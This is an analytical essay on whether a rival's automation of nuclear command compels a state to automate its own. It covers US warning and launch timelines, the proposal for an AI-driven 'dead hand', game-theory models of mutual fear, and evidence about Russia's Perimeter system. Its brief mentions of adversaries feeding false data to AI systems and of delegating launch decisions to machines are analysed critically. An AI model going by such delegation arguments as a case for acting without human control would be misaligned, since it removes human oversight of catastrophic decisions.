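# Whether a Rival's Automation of Its Nuclear Forces Compels a State to Automate Its Own

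## What nuclear automation is and what the dispute is about

Nuclear automation is the use of machines to take over steps in warning of a nuclear attack, deciding how to respond, or sending and carrying out a launch order. It is nearly as old as the long-range missile. In the late 1950s the United States was already using one of the first computer networks to link its air-defence warning with the centres that directed its fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Computers have been part of nuclear warning ever since, so the dispute is over which further steps to automate and whether a state can choose not to.

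Two developments abroad have made that question more pressing in Washington. Russia has a backup command system, Perimeter, that can send a launch order after the country's leaders are dead, and China is building the means to fire on warning of an attack, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". Some American writers argue that such moves force the United States to automate the same steps. Others answer that a state whose weapons and command survive a first strike can take its time deciding how to respond, whatever its rivals do.

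The dispute concerns the nuclear command system, which consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. American texts call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The system must meet two competing requirements. Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that it must always let the military carry out a president's launch order and never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. Proposals for more automation mostly aim to meet the first requirement, while objections are mostly based on the second.

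### One attack, from launch to reply

The example here is a Russian attack on the United States, because outsiders know the American procedure best. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, a land-based intercontinental missile would arrive in about 30 minutes, and a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast in about 15.

Satellites give the first sign of a missile launch, as their infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations relay the data to NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command), Strategic Command (which runs the American nuclear forces) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows this sequence in detail. This stage is already mostly automated. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra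 and Reiner, 2025) describes how software applies fixed rules to recognise a launch and plot its course, then passes the result to human operators to validate.

The operators are there because sensors produce false reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document that newer rules may have replaced. The document divides warning into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the event threatens American interests) and notification (telling the command centres). Planners can tune each task to catch more real launches or to raise fewer false reports, but the document states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false alarms in return for speed when the threat is short-range missiles aimed at forces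 in the field, but not when it is an attack on the homeland. Even in the battlefield system, an operator must normally act twice to release a report, though the site commander may cut that to once in a crisis. If the operator were removed, whoever set the threshold would have fixed the trade-off between speed and false alarms for every future case.

Analysts then have to say how confident they are. The American safeguard is "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. The radars can detect missiles in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat agreement between two kinds of sensor as a condition of any alert. Knight-Boyle describes a looser process, in which the president could hear of an attack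 within minutes and order a reply before the radars had provided any data. Meanwhile, software merges the tracks, predicts where and when each warhead will land, and checks the results against intelligence files. Without analysts, a leader would receive that output with no human opinion of whether it made sense, for instance whether a crisis was under way that might explain an attack.

The decision belongs to the president alone. Officers convene an emergency conference to describe the attack, and if the president wants to discuss nuclear options, they move to a formal decision conference with a book of prepared strike plans. The president may choose a plan, ask for a new one if time allows, or do nothing until the warheads land. Software in the command centres already presents options and their likely consequences. To remove the person from the decision, a government would have to write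 a rule in advance specifying the conditions for firing. Writing on Russia's arrangements, Blair (1993) named two such conditions, which were loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on home soil.

To send an order, the president proves identity with a code from a card. Programs at the Pentagon's command centre then turn the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which the centre can broadcast within a minute. If this step were fully automated, a valid order would go out without a new human decision. An outsider cannot tell from the hardware alone whether a state has automated it fully. The United States developed a rocket in the 1960s to broadcast launch codes if its leaders could not transmit them. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes Perimeter as very similar, but notes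 that experts disagree about how much of it runs without people.

The launch crews act last. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 silo missiles. They check the codes, enter the plan and turn their keys, and the missiles can leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the launch takes four people and about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 minutes according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Launching missiles directly by signal would remove the last people who can notice a fault or refuse an order. The safeguard they provide is limited, though, because two of the five silo crews are enough to launch even if the other three refuse.

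In a 30-minute missile flight, radar confirmation does not come until about minute ten, and sending the order and firing the silo missiles takes about three minutes. That leaves at most 17 minutes to finish the assessment, find the president, hold the conference and decide. Some analysts put the president's own share at under ten. If the missile lands in 15 minutes, everything before the order has to fit into 12. Automating the sending and firing could save at most about three minutes, so a much faster American response would require shortening assessment and decision, where human judgement matters most.

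### Firing on warning or riding out the attack

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option of firing after sensors indicate an attack but before its warheads arrive. The United States keeps this option under the name "launch under attack", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as firing land-based missiles before incoming Russian missiles can destroy their targets. A government that chooses this option must act on sensor data, because its silos may already be destroyed by the time explosions confirm the attack.

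Riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to reply. A state can do this only if it has a second-strike force, which is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and be used in reply. Submarines at sea are the usual example. The explainer *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that, because submarines would survive, deterrence no longer needs the quick launch of land-based missiles. Defenders of the option to launch quickly, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, reply that a president can always wait. They also argue that an enemy has more reason not to attack if it faces both a possible quick launch and a possible later reply.

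Surviving weapons are no use without a launch order, however. A decapitation attack aims to prevent that order by killing leaders or cutting their communications. American precautions include airborne command posts that can take over from the ground centres, and one type of aircraft can itself launch the silo missiles. A state worried about its silos wants automation that speeds up its response, but a state that fears decapitation needs automation that can send an order after its leaders are dead. If its submarines are safe, that order can go out hours after the attack.

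A government can also provide it without machines, through advance delegation, which gives named officers authority beforehand to order a launch if the leadership is lost. From 1957 to 1968, American standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" went further and told commanders to fire an "automatic" full nuclear response at both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The automatic part was a rule for people to carry out, and no computer had to decide anything. President Johnson's advisers urged him to change the orders because of the risk, and he did. Blair presumed in 1993 that some delegation was still in force, but Knight-Boyle, using later evidence, finds that the last formal authority of this kind appears to have ended in 1992.

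Much writing on nuclear automation blurs the distinction between automated and automatic modes. In automated mode, machines may do nearly everything, but a person takes the final step. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on, it proceeds when set conditions hold, without any further human decision. The current American system is automated. Since 2022, official policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

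Having a person at the final step is a weaker guarantee than it first appears. Shanahan, a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that errors in intelligence or warning software can shape what leaders believe long before they decide, and that people under extreme time pressure tend to over-trust machines. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command system or its formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the United States has begun integrating advanced AI. Their evidence is mostly official statements about modernisation and AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which does not establish that a model is inside the command system. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include decades-old rule-based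 warning software.

### Two claims that writers run together

The statement that a rival's automation "forces" a state to follow can be a prediction that governments will match a rival that automates, or a claim that the rival's automation makes matching the sensible choice. Shanahan comes close to the prediction when he writes that, without agreements or norms, some state will become more likely to build AI into nuclear command, though he plainly does not recommend doing so. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, the 2019 proposal for an American automated response system, makes the second claim and bases it on the shrinking time between the start of an attack and its arrival.

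Either claim could be true without the other. Governments might match a rival because they misread intelligence or dislike seeming behind, without becoming any safer. They might also have a good reason to match and still refuse because they do not trust the machines. The record of what states have built is evidence about the prediction. The claim about reasons depends on whether the rival's automation has taken something away, such as a state's confidence that it could retaliate, and whether automating the same step would restore it. Someone who argues "They will all do it, so we must" has not addressed either question. A rival that gives up human control is more likely to launch by mistake, which endangers everyone, but it does not follow that a second state would be safer if it did the same.

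Judging the dispute therefore means answering five questions:

- What has the rival automated? Software that speeds up warning, a system that sends an order after leaders are dead, and a missile that fires with no crew call for different answers, and public evidence about all of them is patchy.
- Does it endanger one's forces or one's command? A rival may have made its own retaliation more certain without becoming any better at destroying silos, finding submarines or killing leaders.
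- Does it give the rival power to coerce? A government that can credibly say its reply is out of its hands might win concessions in a crisis even if the military balance has not moved.
- What would matching cost? Much depends on the step. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, ties the risk of any use of AI in this field to the role left to humans, to whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and to whether it favours attack or defence.
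- What have states done? If rivals' automation really compels imitation, several decades of nuclear competition should have left examples of it.

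## Stating the case for matching and the condition on which it holds

The best-known case for automating the American response comes from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear command who taught for the US Air Force. Their 2019 article, which Air University hosts, argues in five steps:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons leave American leaders less time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival.
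2. In that time the command system has to detect the attack, settle on a response and send the order, and it may now be too slow.
3. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it cannot prevent a reply, so a command system that may be too slow makes an attack more tempting.
4. The current modernisation plan swaps old equipment for new equipment of the same kind, which will not win back the lost minutes.
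5. Every other remedy has serious drawbacks.

They conclude only that the United States may need an AI-based system that detects an attack, chooses a response and directs it. They write that they care less about which remedy the country adopts than about getting it to face the loss of time.

Perimeter plays only a small part in the article's argument, although readers often take the article for a call to copy Russia, as its title encourages them to. None of the five premises depends on Russia keeping the system. Lowther and McGiffin cite it as a precedent and say Soviet leaders meant to switch it on only if they feared losing control of their forces. Their alarm is about Russian missiles. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and they worry that stealthy cruise missiles could knock out command centres ahead of a main attack.

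The first alternative they list is a stronger second-strike force. It would put missiles on roads and rails instead of in silos, and the military would plan to absorb a surprise first strike. They grant that such a force could persuade an enemy that its new weapons had gained it nothing. Before turning to automation, their fourth option, they also consider attacking first on intelligence that an enemy is preparing to strike, and stationing American missiles close enough to rivals to frighten them into arms control.

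Their objections to the second-strike option are the cost of redoing the modernisation plan, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. The objection about deaths is weaker than it seems, because an automated launch does not stop missiles already in the air. It saves American lives only if it deters the attack, which a survivable force would also do, or if it destroys enemy missiles before they are launched.

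The system Lowther and McGiffin propose goes further than Perimeter, which they describe as closer to a dead man's switch. The president would approve a set of responses beforehand, and software would then assess the incoming attack, choose the response that fits and order it. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before it fired. In automatic mode, it would therefore make the decision itself, on sensor data alone. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that nuclear war offers no practice rounds for a machine to learn from, and that software that merely matches attacks to approved options would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". McGiffin still defends the position in *Enhancing Decision-Making*, a NucleCast podcast episode about an AI-enabled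 command system with a dead hand.

### O'Brien's reply and Lowther's answer

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise on which the rest of the argument depends, that Russia's new weapons cut warning time. He found that few of them do. Avangard, a glider that is launched on a missile and then manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time but less idea of where it will land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports and submarine bases, but it can't reach the bomber base in Nebraska, and some missile submarines are always at sea. O'Brien thinks most of these weapons are meant to get around American missile defences, which is also how Vladimir Putin has presented them.

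O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are hard to detect and could hit Washington, but answers that this has been true for decades, since the Soviet Union could have used dozens of attack submarines for the purpose. This rebuts the claim that something has changed, but it does not show that American leaders were safe before.

O'Brien also objects that a machine would handle the decision badly even if the time to decide had shrunk. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a computer's mastery of the board game Go, but a Go player can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them once fighting began. A system that ignored missing data would be no safer than the people it replaced, and one that reacted to it might fire because a cable had failed. O'Brien would instead use AI to help analysts, and gives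 an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear warhead storage site and later in Cuba, just before the missile crisis, but nobody connected the photographs until January 1963. Software that had done so in time would have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, that nuclear warheads might already be there.

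Lowther (2019) replied in October, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that critics had attacked an argument he had not made. He restated his fundamental premise as "attack time compression" and said he had chosen the title to draw readers in. His more important argument concerns the command system, which has a "thick line", its full peacetime network, and a "thin line", the part that should survive an attack. Lowther fears that after the warheads land, both could fail before the president has finished deciding. A launch order might then never reach the surviving weapons, whereas the president can wait if the thin line holds. Lowther and O'Brien disagree far more about whether it would hold than about the speed of gliders, and O'Brien's remedies, such as mobile command posts and sealed orders aboard submarines, directly address the risk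 that it would fail.

Lowther also predicted that AI's limitations would shrink, and pointed out that people make mistakes too. He has been right about the pace of progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. But the paper also cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced systems, so O'Brien's worry that an enemy could feed the machine false data holds up better than his doubts about its ability.

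In the October article, Lowther argues that Russia and China are integrating AI into their defences without Western scruples, and that competition with them may "force" the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders now rule out. The original article barely made this argument from what rivals automate, and Lowther's only explanation of how it would happen is that fear and self-interest usually beat morality. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that the pressure might have little effect on a state with secure second-strike forces, which can tolerate some variation in speed because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin had observed that a second strike means someone has already suffered a first one. That is true, but the ability to retaliate is meant to deter the first strike.

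### How mutual fear could push both sides to automate

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supplies the mechanism that Lowther left out, in a general theory of arms races. It describes a race driven by fear, in which only those willing to compromise on safety remain competitive. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear decisions, arguing that an AI race would speed up warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. This could tempt governments, especially those of weaker states that are falling behind, to delegate launch decisions to machines.

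*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes such a race, in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones. The minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival holds back, which brings a decisive edge in the air. Next comes rough parity if both hold back, then a dangerous and expensive race if both press ahead. The worst outcome is to hold back alone and be overrun. With that ranking, the minister should press ahead whatever the rival does. But the ranking holds because a large fleet of autonomous drones can defeat piloted aircraft. Automating launch orders gives a state no such advantage over a rival whose president sends them more slowly, unless the president's order never gets out.

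In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained why this difference matters. He defined the security dilemma as the tendency of measures that make one state safer to make others less safe. Its strongest driver is the harm a state would suffer if it showed restraint and its rival did not. If that harm would be ruinous, the state has to arm on the first ambiguous sign of danger, but if it would be bearable, the state can wait to see what the rival does and then choose. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy, Jervis wrote, "need not match, or more than match, any others' arms in peacetime". He thought that submarine missiles came close to making one side's arsenal independent of the other's, since they are poor weapons for attacking other submarines.

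Jervis himself raised two objections to this. Observers may read a failure to respond as weakness, and a rival with more weapons might fight a slow nuclear war of attrition instead of striking all at once. The first objection could apply to automation, and belongs with the question of coercion. The second would be a reason to buy more missiles but hardly a reason to launch faster, since a war of attrition leaves time to think. Jervis also gives a cautionary example for the argument that "they will do it, so we must." In 1903, a British army memorandum on railways near the Persian and Afghan border compared the outcomes if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. It recommended building without listing the outcome in which neither side built a railway.

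Fear can lead to war even when neither side wants one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up at war through each suspecting that the other expects an attack. In the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

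Schelling's first result, that suspicion does not build up gradually, is reassuring. In an example where peace has a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, each side knows that the other has some fixed chance of attacking for no good reason. Striking first is better only if that chance exceeds 50%. Below that level, knowing that the other side is also worried gives neither side more reason to attack, because both can see that neither has enough reason to strike. Above it, both attack.

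The result changes when Schelling adds a warning system that can miss fewer attacks only by raising more false alarms. A state that grows more afraid of attack makes its system more sensitive, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival now has more to fear and does the same. Both can end up with settings that they would prefer to relax together. Agreeing to do so is difficult because the settings are decision rules that an outsider cannot inspect.

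This is the most serious version of the race argument for nuclear automation, since a rule for when a machine should fire is such a setting. But it holds only if there is an advantage in firing first, or at least promptly. Schelling argued that if both sides' forces could survive an attack, neither would gain much by attacking first, and each could take the time to check a doubtful alarm. His *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, which reached Air Force readers in 1960, likewise called for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

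### A test for matching

In these arguments, automation improves the chance of deterring attack but raises the chance of starting a war by mistake. Simple arithmetic can be used to compare the two effects. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a rival would attack if it were sure of no reply, and let *R* be the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation. If the risk of attack falls in proportion to *R*, the yearly risk of a deliberate attack is *q* × (1 − *R*).

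Now suppose that automating some step raises the chance of retaliation from *R₀* to *R₁*, and adds a yearly risk *a* that the machine starts a war by accident. If a deliberate attack and an accidental war are equally bad, the state should automate only if

*q* × (*R₁* − *R₀*) > *a*

The case for matching holds only if matching lowers the yearly risk of deliberate attack by more than it raises the yearly risk of accidental war. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q*.

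Suppose *q* is 1% a year, which is a pessimistic assumption about any government. A state that could raise its chance of retaliating from 95% to 99% by automating would cut its yearly risk of attack by 1% × 0.04, or 0.04%. That justifies at most one added accident in 2,500 years. If the state started at 50% and faced the same rival, the same machine would cut the risk by 1% × 0.49, or 0.49%, and the state could accept one added accident in about 200 years. The lower starting point makes the acceptable accident rate about twelve times higher.

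The more damage an accidental war would do relative to a deliberate attack, the fewer accidents the state could tolerate. If an accidental war would do only half as much damage, perhaps because it began with a single missile and leaders stopped it, the state could tolerate twice as many accidents as it could if the losses were equal.

Passing the test is also not sufficient to justify automation, because other measures could make retaliation more likely at less risk. If mobile command posts could raise the chance of retaliation from 50% to 97% without adding any risk of accident, automation would add only two more percentage points. That gain would justify a risk of at most one accident in 5,000 years.

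### When the rival's move changes the answer

Whether a rival's automation compels a state to automate too depends on how that state fares under the four combinations of slow and automated forces. Each table below gives the number of nuclear wars that one state should expect in 10,000 years. The count includes deliberate attacks on that state and accidental wars started by either side's machines, because an accident hurts both. As before, *q* is 1%, a slow state has a 95% chance of retaliating unless otherwise stated, and an automated state has a 99% chance.

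Suppose first that each side's automation causes 3 accidental wars in 10,000 years.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **We stay slow** | 5 | 8 |
| **We automate** | 4 | 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Automating lowers the state's figure from 5 to 4 if its rival has not automated, and from 8 to 7 if it has. But if both automate, each ends up at 7 instead of the 5 they would have had under joint restraint. The dilemma exists because each government counts the accidents it will suffer from its own machine but ignores the equal harm to its rival. With these inputs, it arises only if each machine causes between 2 and 4 accidental wars in 10,000 years. Below 2, both sides are better off automated, and above 4, neither has a reason to automate.

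In this game, the state gains exactly as much from automating when its rival is slow as when its rival is fast. The rival's decision therefore gives it no new reason to automate, and the usual talk of matching is misleading. The rival's restraint could still be part of a bargain. Jervis notes that players who meet repeatedly can sustain one and that inspection helps, but inspection is hard here because, as Schelling points out, the settings are invisible.

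In the next case, each machine causes 10 accidental wars in 10,000 years, and the rival's automation also helps it attack. The rival might be able to find and kill leaders so quickly that a slow state's chance of retaliating drops to 50%.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **We stay slow** | 5 | 60 |
| **We automate** | 11 | 21 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who eat well if they all help trap a stag, while those who wait for it go hungry if someone else runs after a rabbit. Staying slow is best if the rival stays slow, but matching is much better once the rival automates. Here a rival can compel imitation, and suspicion alone may be enough, because with these numbers a state should automate if it thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that its rival will. Verification is therefore very valuable, as is anything that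 lowers the 60.

Finally, keep the machines that cause 10 accidents but let the rival's automation do nothing to the state's ability to retaliate.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **We stay slow** | 5 | 15 |
| **We automate** | 11 | 21 |

Staying slow is best in both columns. The rival's choice still harms the slow state by tripling its expected number of wars from 5 to 15, and its government would be right to protest. Matching the rival would add another 6, for a total of 21.

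### What the straight line hides

The assumption that risk falls in proportion to the chance of retaliation makes the sums easy, but few theories of deterrence would endorse it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race to advanced AI, includes a nuclear standoff for comparison and works out when a calculating attacker would strike. The attacker needs a prize worth more than

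(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the victim, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* a fixed cost of acting. Since 1 − π is the chance of retaliation, and *I* is small beside *D*, one can read off how large the prize has to be. At a 50% chance of retaliation it must equal the destruction of the attacker's own country. At 95% it must be 19 times as large, and at 99% it must be 99 times as large.

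Hardly any prize is worth even one such loss. On this view, a calculating government is deterred well before the chance of retaliation reaches 50%, and raising that chance from 95% to 99% gains nothing. If the prize were worth a tenth of the damage, a 10% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter. Using the straight line amounts to assuming that the chance of retaliation needed to deter the rival is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. It therefore probably overstates the value of the last few percentage points, which are the ones a state with submarines at sea would gain by automating.

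It could also underrate them. A leader who is convinced that war is coming anyway, or who badly misjudges the odds, might be deterred only by near-certain retaliation. In the extreme case, where the breaking point certainly lies between 95% and 99%, automation would remove the whole 1% yearly risk and justify one accident in a century. Anyone defending matching for a state that is already secure has to argue that its rival is roughly of this kind.

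Two other simplifications matter. The test uses the chance of retaliation that the rival perceives, so a machine that a government keeps secret adds a risk of accidents without adding deterrence. The test also treats *q* as fixed. If the rival sees American automation as preparation for a first strike, its fear could raise *q* and offset part of the safety the state hoped to gain.

### Which inputs a rival's automation can change

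Suppose the rival's machines carry a yearly risk *b* of starting a war by accident. A slow state faces a total risk of *q* × (1 − *R₀*) + *b*. If it automates, the total becomes *q* × (1 − *R₁*) + *a* + *b*. Because *b* appears in both sums, the rival's accident risk is not in itself a reason for the state to automate.

Schelling's warning model allows an exception. It assumes that a state that answers an attack with its own does better than one caught waiting, so a rival more likely to launch by mistake makes a sensitive alarm more valuable. That assumption holds for a state whose forces would not survive a first strike, or one that expects a prompt reply to limit the damage. For a state that can ride out the attack, a prompt reply to a rival's accidental launch mostly ensures that the accident becomes a full-scale war.

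A rival's automation can therefore matter through *q*, *R₀*, *R₁* or *a*, and different systems affect different variables. A backup like Perimeter makes Russia's reply to an American attack more certain. A War on the Rocks article calls the Soviet original a fundamentally defensive system, and in that role it doesn't threaten American submarines or the aircraft that carry American launch orders, so *R₀* is unchanged. A Chinese ability to fire on warning also leaves *R₀* unchanged, since it protects Chinese missiles from destruction in their silos. Either system might make its owner bolder in a crisis, which would raise *q*. That claim needs its own evidence, and even if *q* doubled to 2%, a state with a 95% chance of retaliating could accept only one added accident in 1,250 years.

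Automation that helped a rival track submarines or cut off launch orders would be different, because it would lower *R₀*. The threatened government would still have to show that automating its own response would raise the chance of retaliation again. Sending orders automatically cannot help if the submarines have been destroyed, nor can firing silo missiles faster if the attack has already destroyed the sensors that the automatic system relies on. The rival's system may also raise *a*, because two automatic systems monitoring each other could each classify the other's precautions as preparations to attack, with no person involved to wait for a second report.

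## Finding out what Russia has automated

Perimeter is one of several systems that Soviet engineers built to send a launch order after an attack had wrecked the normal channels. It has a reputation as a machine that could start a nuclear war on its own, mostly because people confuse it with "Dead Hand," a loose name for the wider arrangement, which includes the rules on who may give the order when the leaders are dead. Sending the order is clearly automated, but it is harder to establish how much of the decision to give it is automated too.

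### From the first alarm to the last missile

In peacetime, Russian launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, describes the steps that change this in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). When satellites or radars detect missiles, software raises an alarm and classifies it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at the warning and air-defence command centres may have to confirm the alarm, although the most serious ones possibly go up the chain automatically, with the officers' assessment following. The duty officer at the General Staff then sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree on what to do, they send the preliminary command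 from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases".

That command allows a later launch order to travel through the system but launches nothing, so leaders can issue it without being certain of an attack. The General Staff then waits for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Once it arrives, the leaders may order a launch or decide against one. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have dismissed a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

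The backup arrangement matters if the leaders are gone by then. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, under certain conditions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three:

- Equipment must confirm that there is no contact with the supreme commander.
- Detectors that pick up seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions must register explosions on national territory.
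- The supreme commander must already have authorised this kind of reply.

Because of the last condition, the arrangement cannot start from nothing. Someone in the leadership has to act while still alive.

If the conditions hold and officers in the protected post decide to send the order, command rockets take off. Each carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Surviving silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews. According to the 2001 chapter, submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too. The first command rocket was a converted silo missile, and later versions are carried on mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy.

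Perimeter fully automates the last step in launching the silo missiles, which removes the safeguard that launch crews provide in the American system. The officers in the bunker are the last people who can stop the launch, so it matters a great deal whether they really make the decision.

### Whether a person decides in the bunker

The American analyst Bruce Blair made the system public in 1993, and The Independent reported his claim as a "Doomsday machine" that Boris Yeltsin had inherited. Blair wrote of Russia's "automatic launching". *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Mikhail Khodorkovsky, 2026) says Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post made the final decision. On that account, "automatic" correctly describes how the missiles fire once a command rocket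 is in the air, but not the decision to launch that rocket.

Blair wrote that the United States had its own version of the Russian arrangement, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The comparison is a good one because, if Yarynich is right, the Russians also delegate authority in advance, but use equipment to stop the delegates from acting until the conditions are met.

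Soviet designers considered going further. Under the original plan, which the 2001 chapter describes, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless they sent a stop order within a set time. A leader who doubted a warning could thus activate the system, wait, and cancel the launch if the alarm proved false. Officials rejected the plan because they could not be sure that anyone could stop the process once it had begun. Rodina's *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026) dates the decree ordering Perimeter's development to 30 August 1974. The system entered service in January 1985.

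The best document on the question is an internal memorandum from 1985, which Podvig published on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). Its writer, Oleg Belyakov, headed the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. He complained that officials had neglected a proposal "to create a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The memorandum is strong evidence that the Soviet Union had no such system at the time, because Belyakov wanted one and was writing privately to colleagues. It does not show what happened after 1985.

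Podvig has described the automatic option differently over time. The 2001 chapter concludes that Perimeter was apparently never deployed in a form that allowed the command rockets to launch automatically. In the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces post, Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine. By 2026 he was writing that the capability had existed in the 1980s. These statements are consistent if the equipment could have run without people but the leadership never adopted that mode. However, Belyakov's wish to "create" such a system suggests that more was missing than permission to turn it on.

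### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

The question returned to the news in September 2026, when the Danish outlet Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), an investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Danwatch's reporters had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. Thousands of the orders, starting in 2018, were for "Object 1335", a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals.

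The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) gives the most complete figures for the bunker. Between 2018 and August 2024, Russia ordered at least 22,000 metric tons of steel, 56,500 tons of cement and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable for the site. Construction records list at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. In 2019 Russia added about 5 megawatts of refrigeration capacity, which a bunker would need if it ran transmitters and computers continuously. It also bought filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

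This is good evidence that Russia has built a large command post meant to keep working during a nuclear war. It also suggests that people will be inside, since one document calls for permanent facilities for staff on combat duty. But the staff could be there to take the final decision or only to keep the equipment running, and orders for steel and cable would look the same in both cases.

The evidence about automation comes from retired and serving officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) traces what Khalin and others have published. In 2022 Khalin wrote that work was under way at the bunker to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that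 the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike.

In his most discussed statement, Khalin said the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In automatic mode, no officer in the bunker would have to approve the order once the leadership had switched the system on. Khodorkovsky treats this as a change made by the modernisation.

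Khalin is the best available witness that an automatic mode exists today, because he worked on the equipment. But he was writing in a newspaper for missile veterans about a project that had taken up much of his career, so his account of how well it works should be treated with some caution. His claim about what the system can do also does not establish that any Russian leader has ever selected the automatic mode or plans to.

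### Reactivated, or never switched off?

Danwatch's reporters concluded that Russia had reactivated a dormant system. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford, told them that the Russians were probably "putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, disagreed because nobody had ever deactivated the system. He accepted that the upgrade was significant but saw no sign that it had changed how Russian nuclear command works. He considered a command post that can survive an attack a normal part of running nuclear forces.

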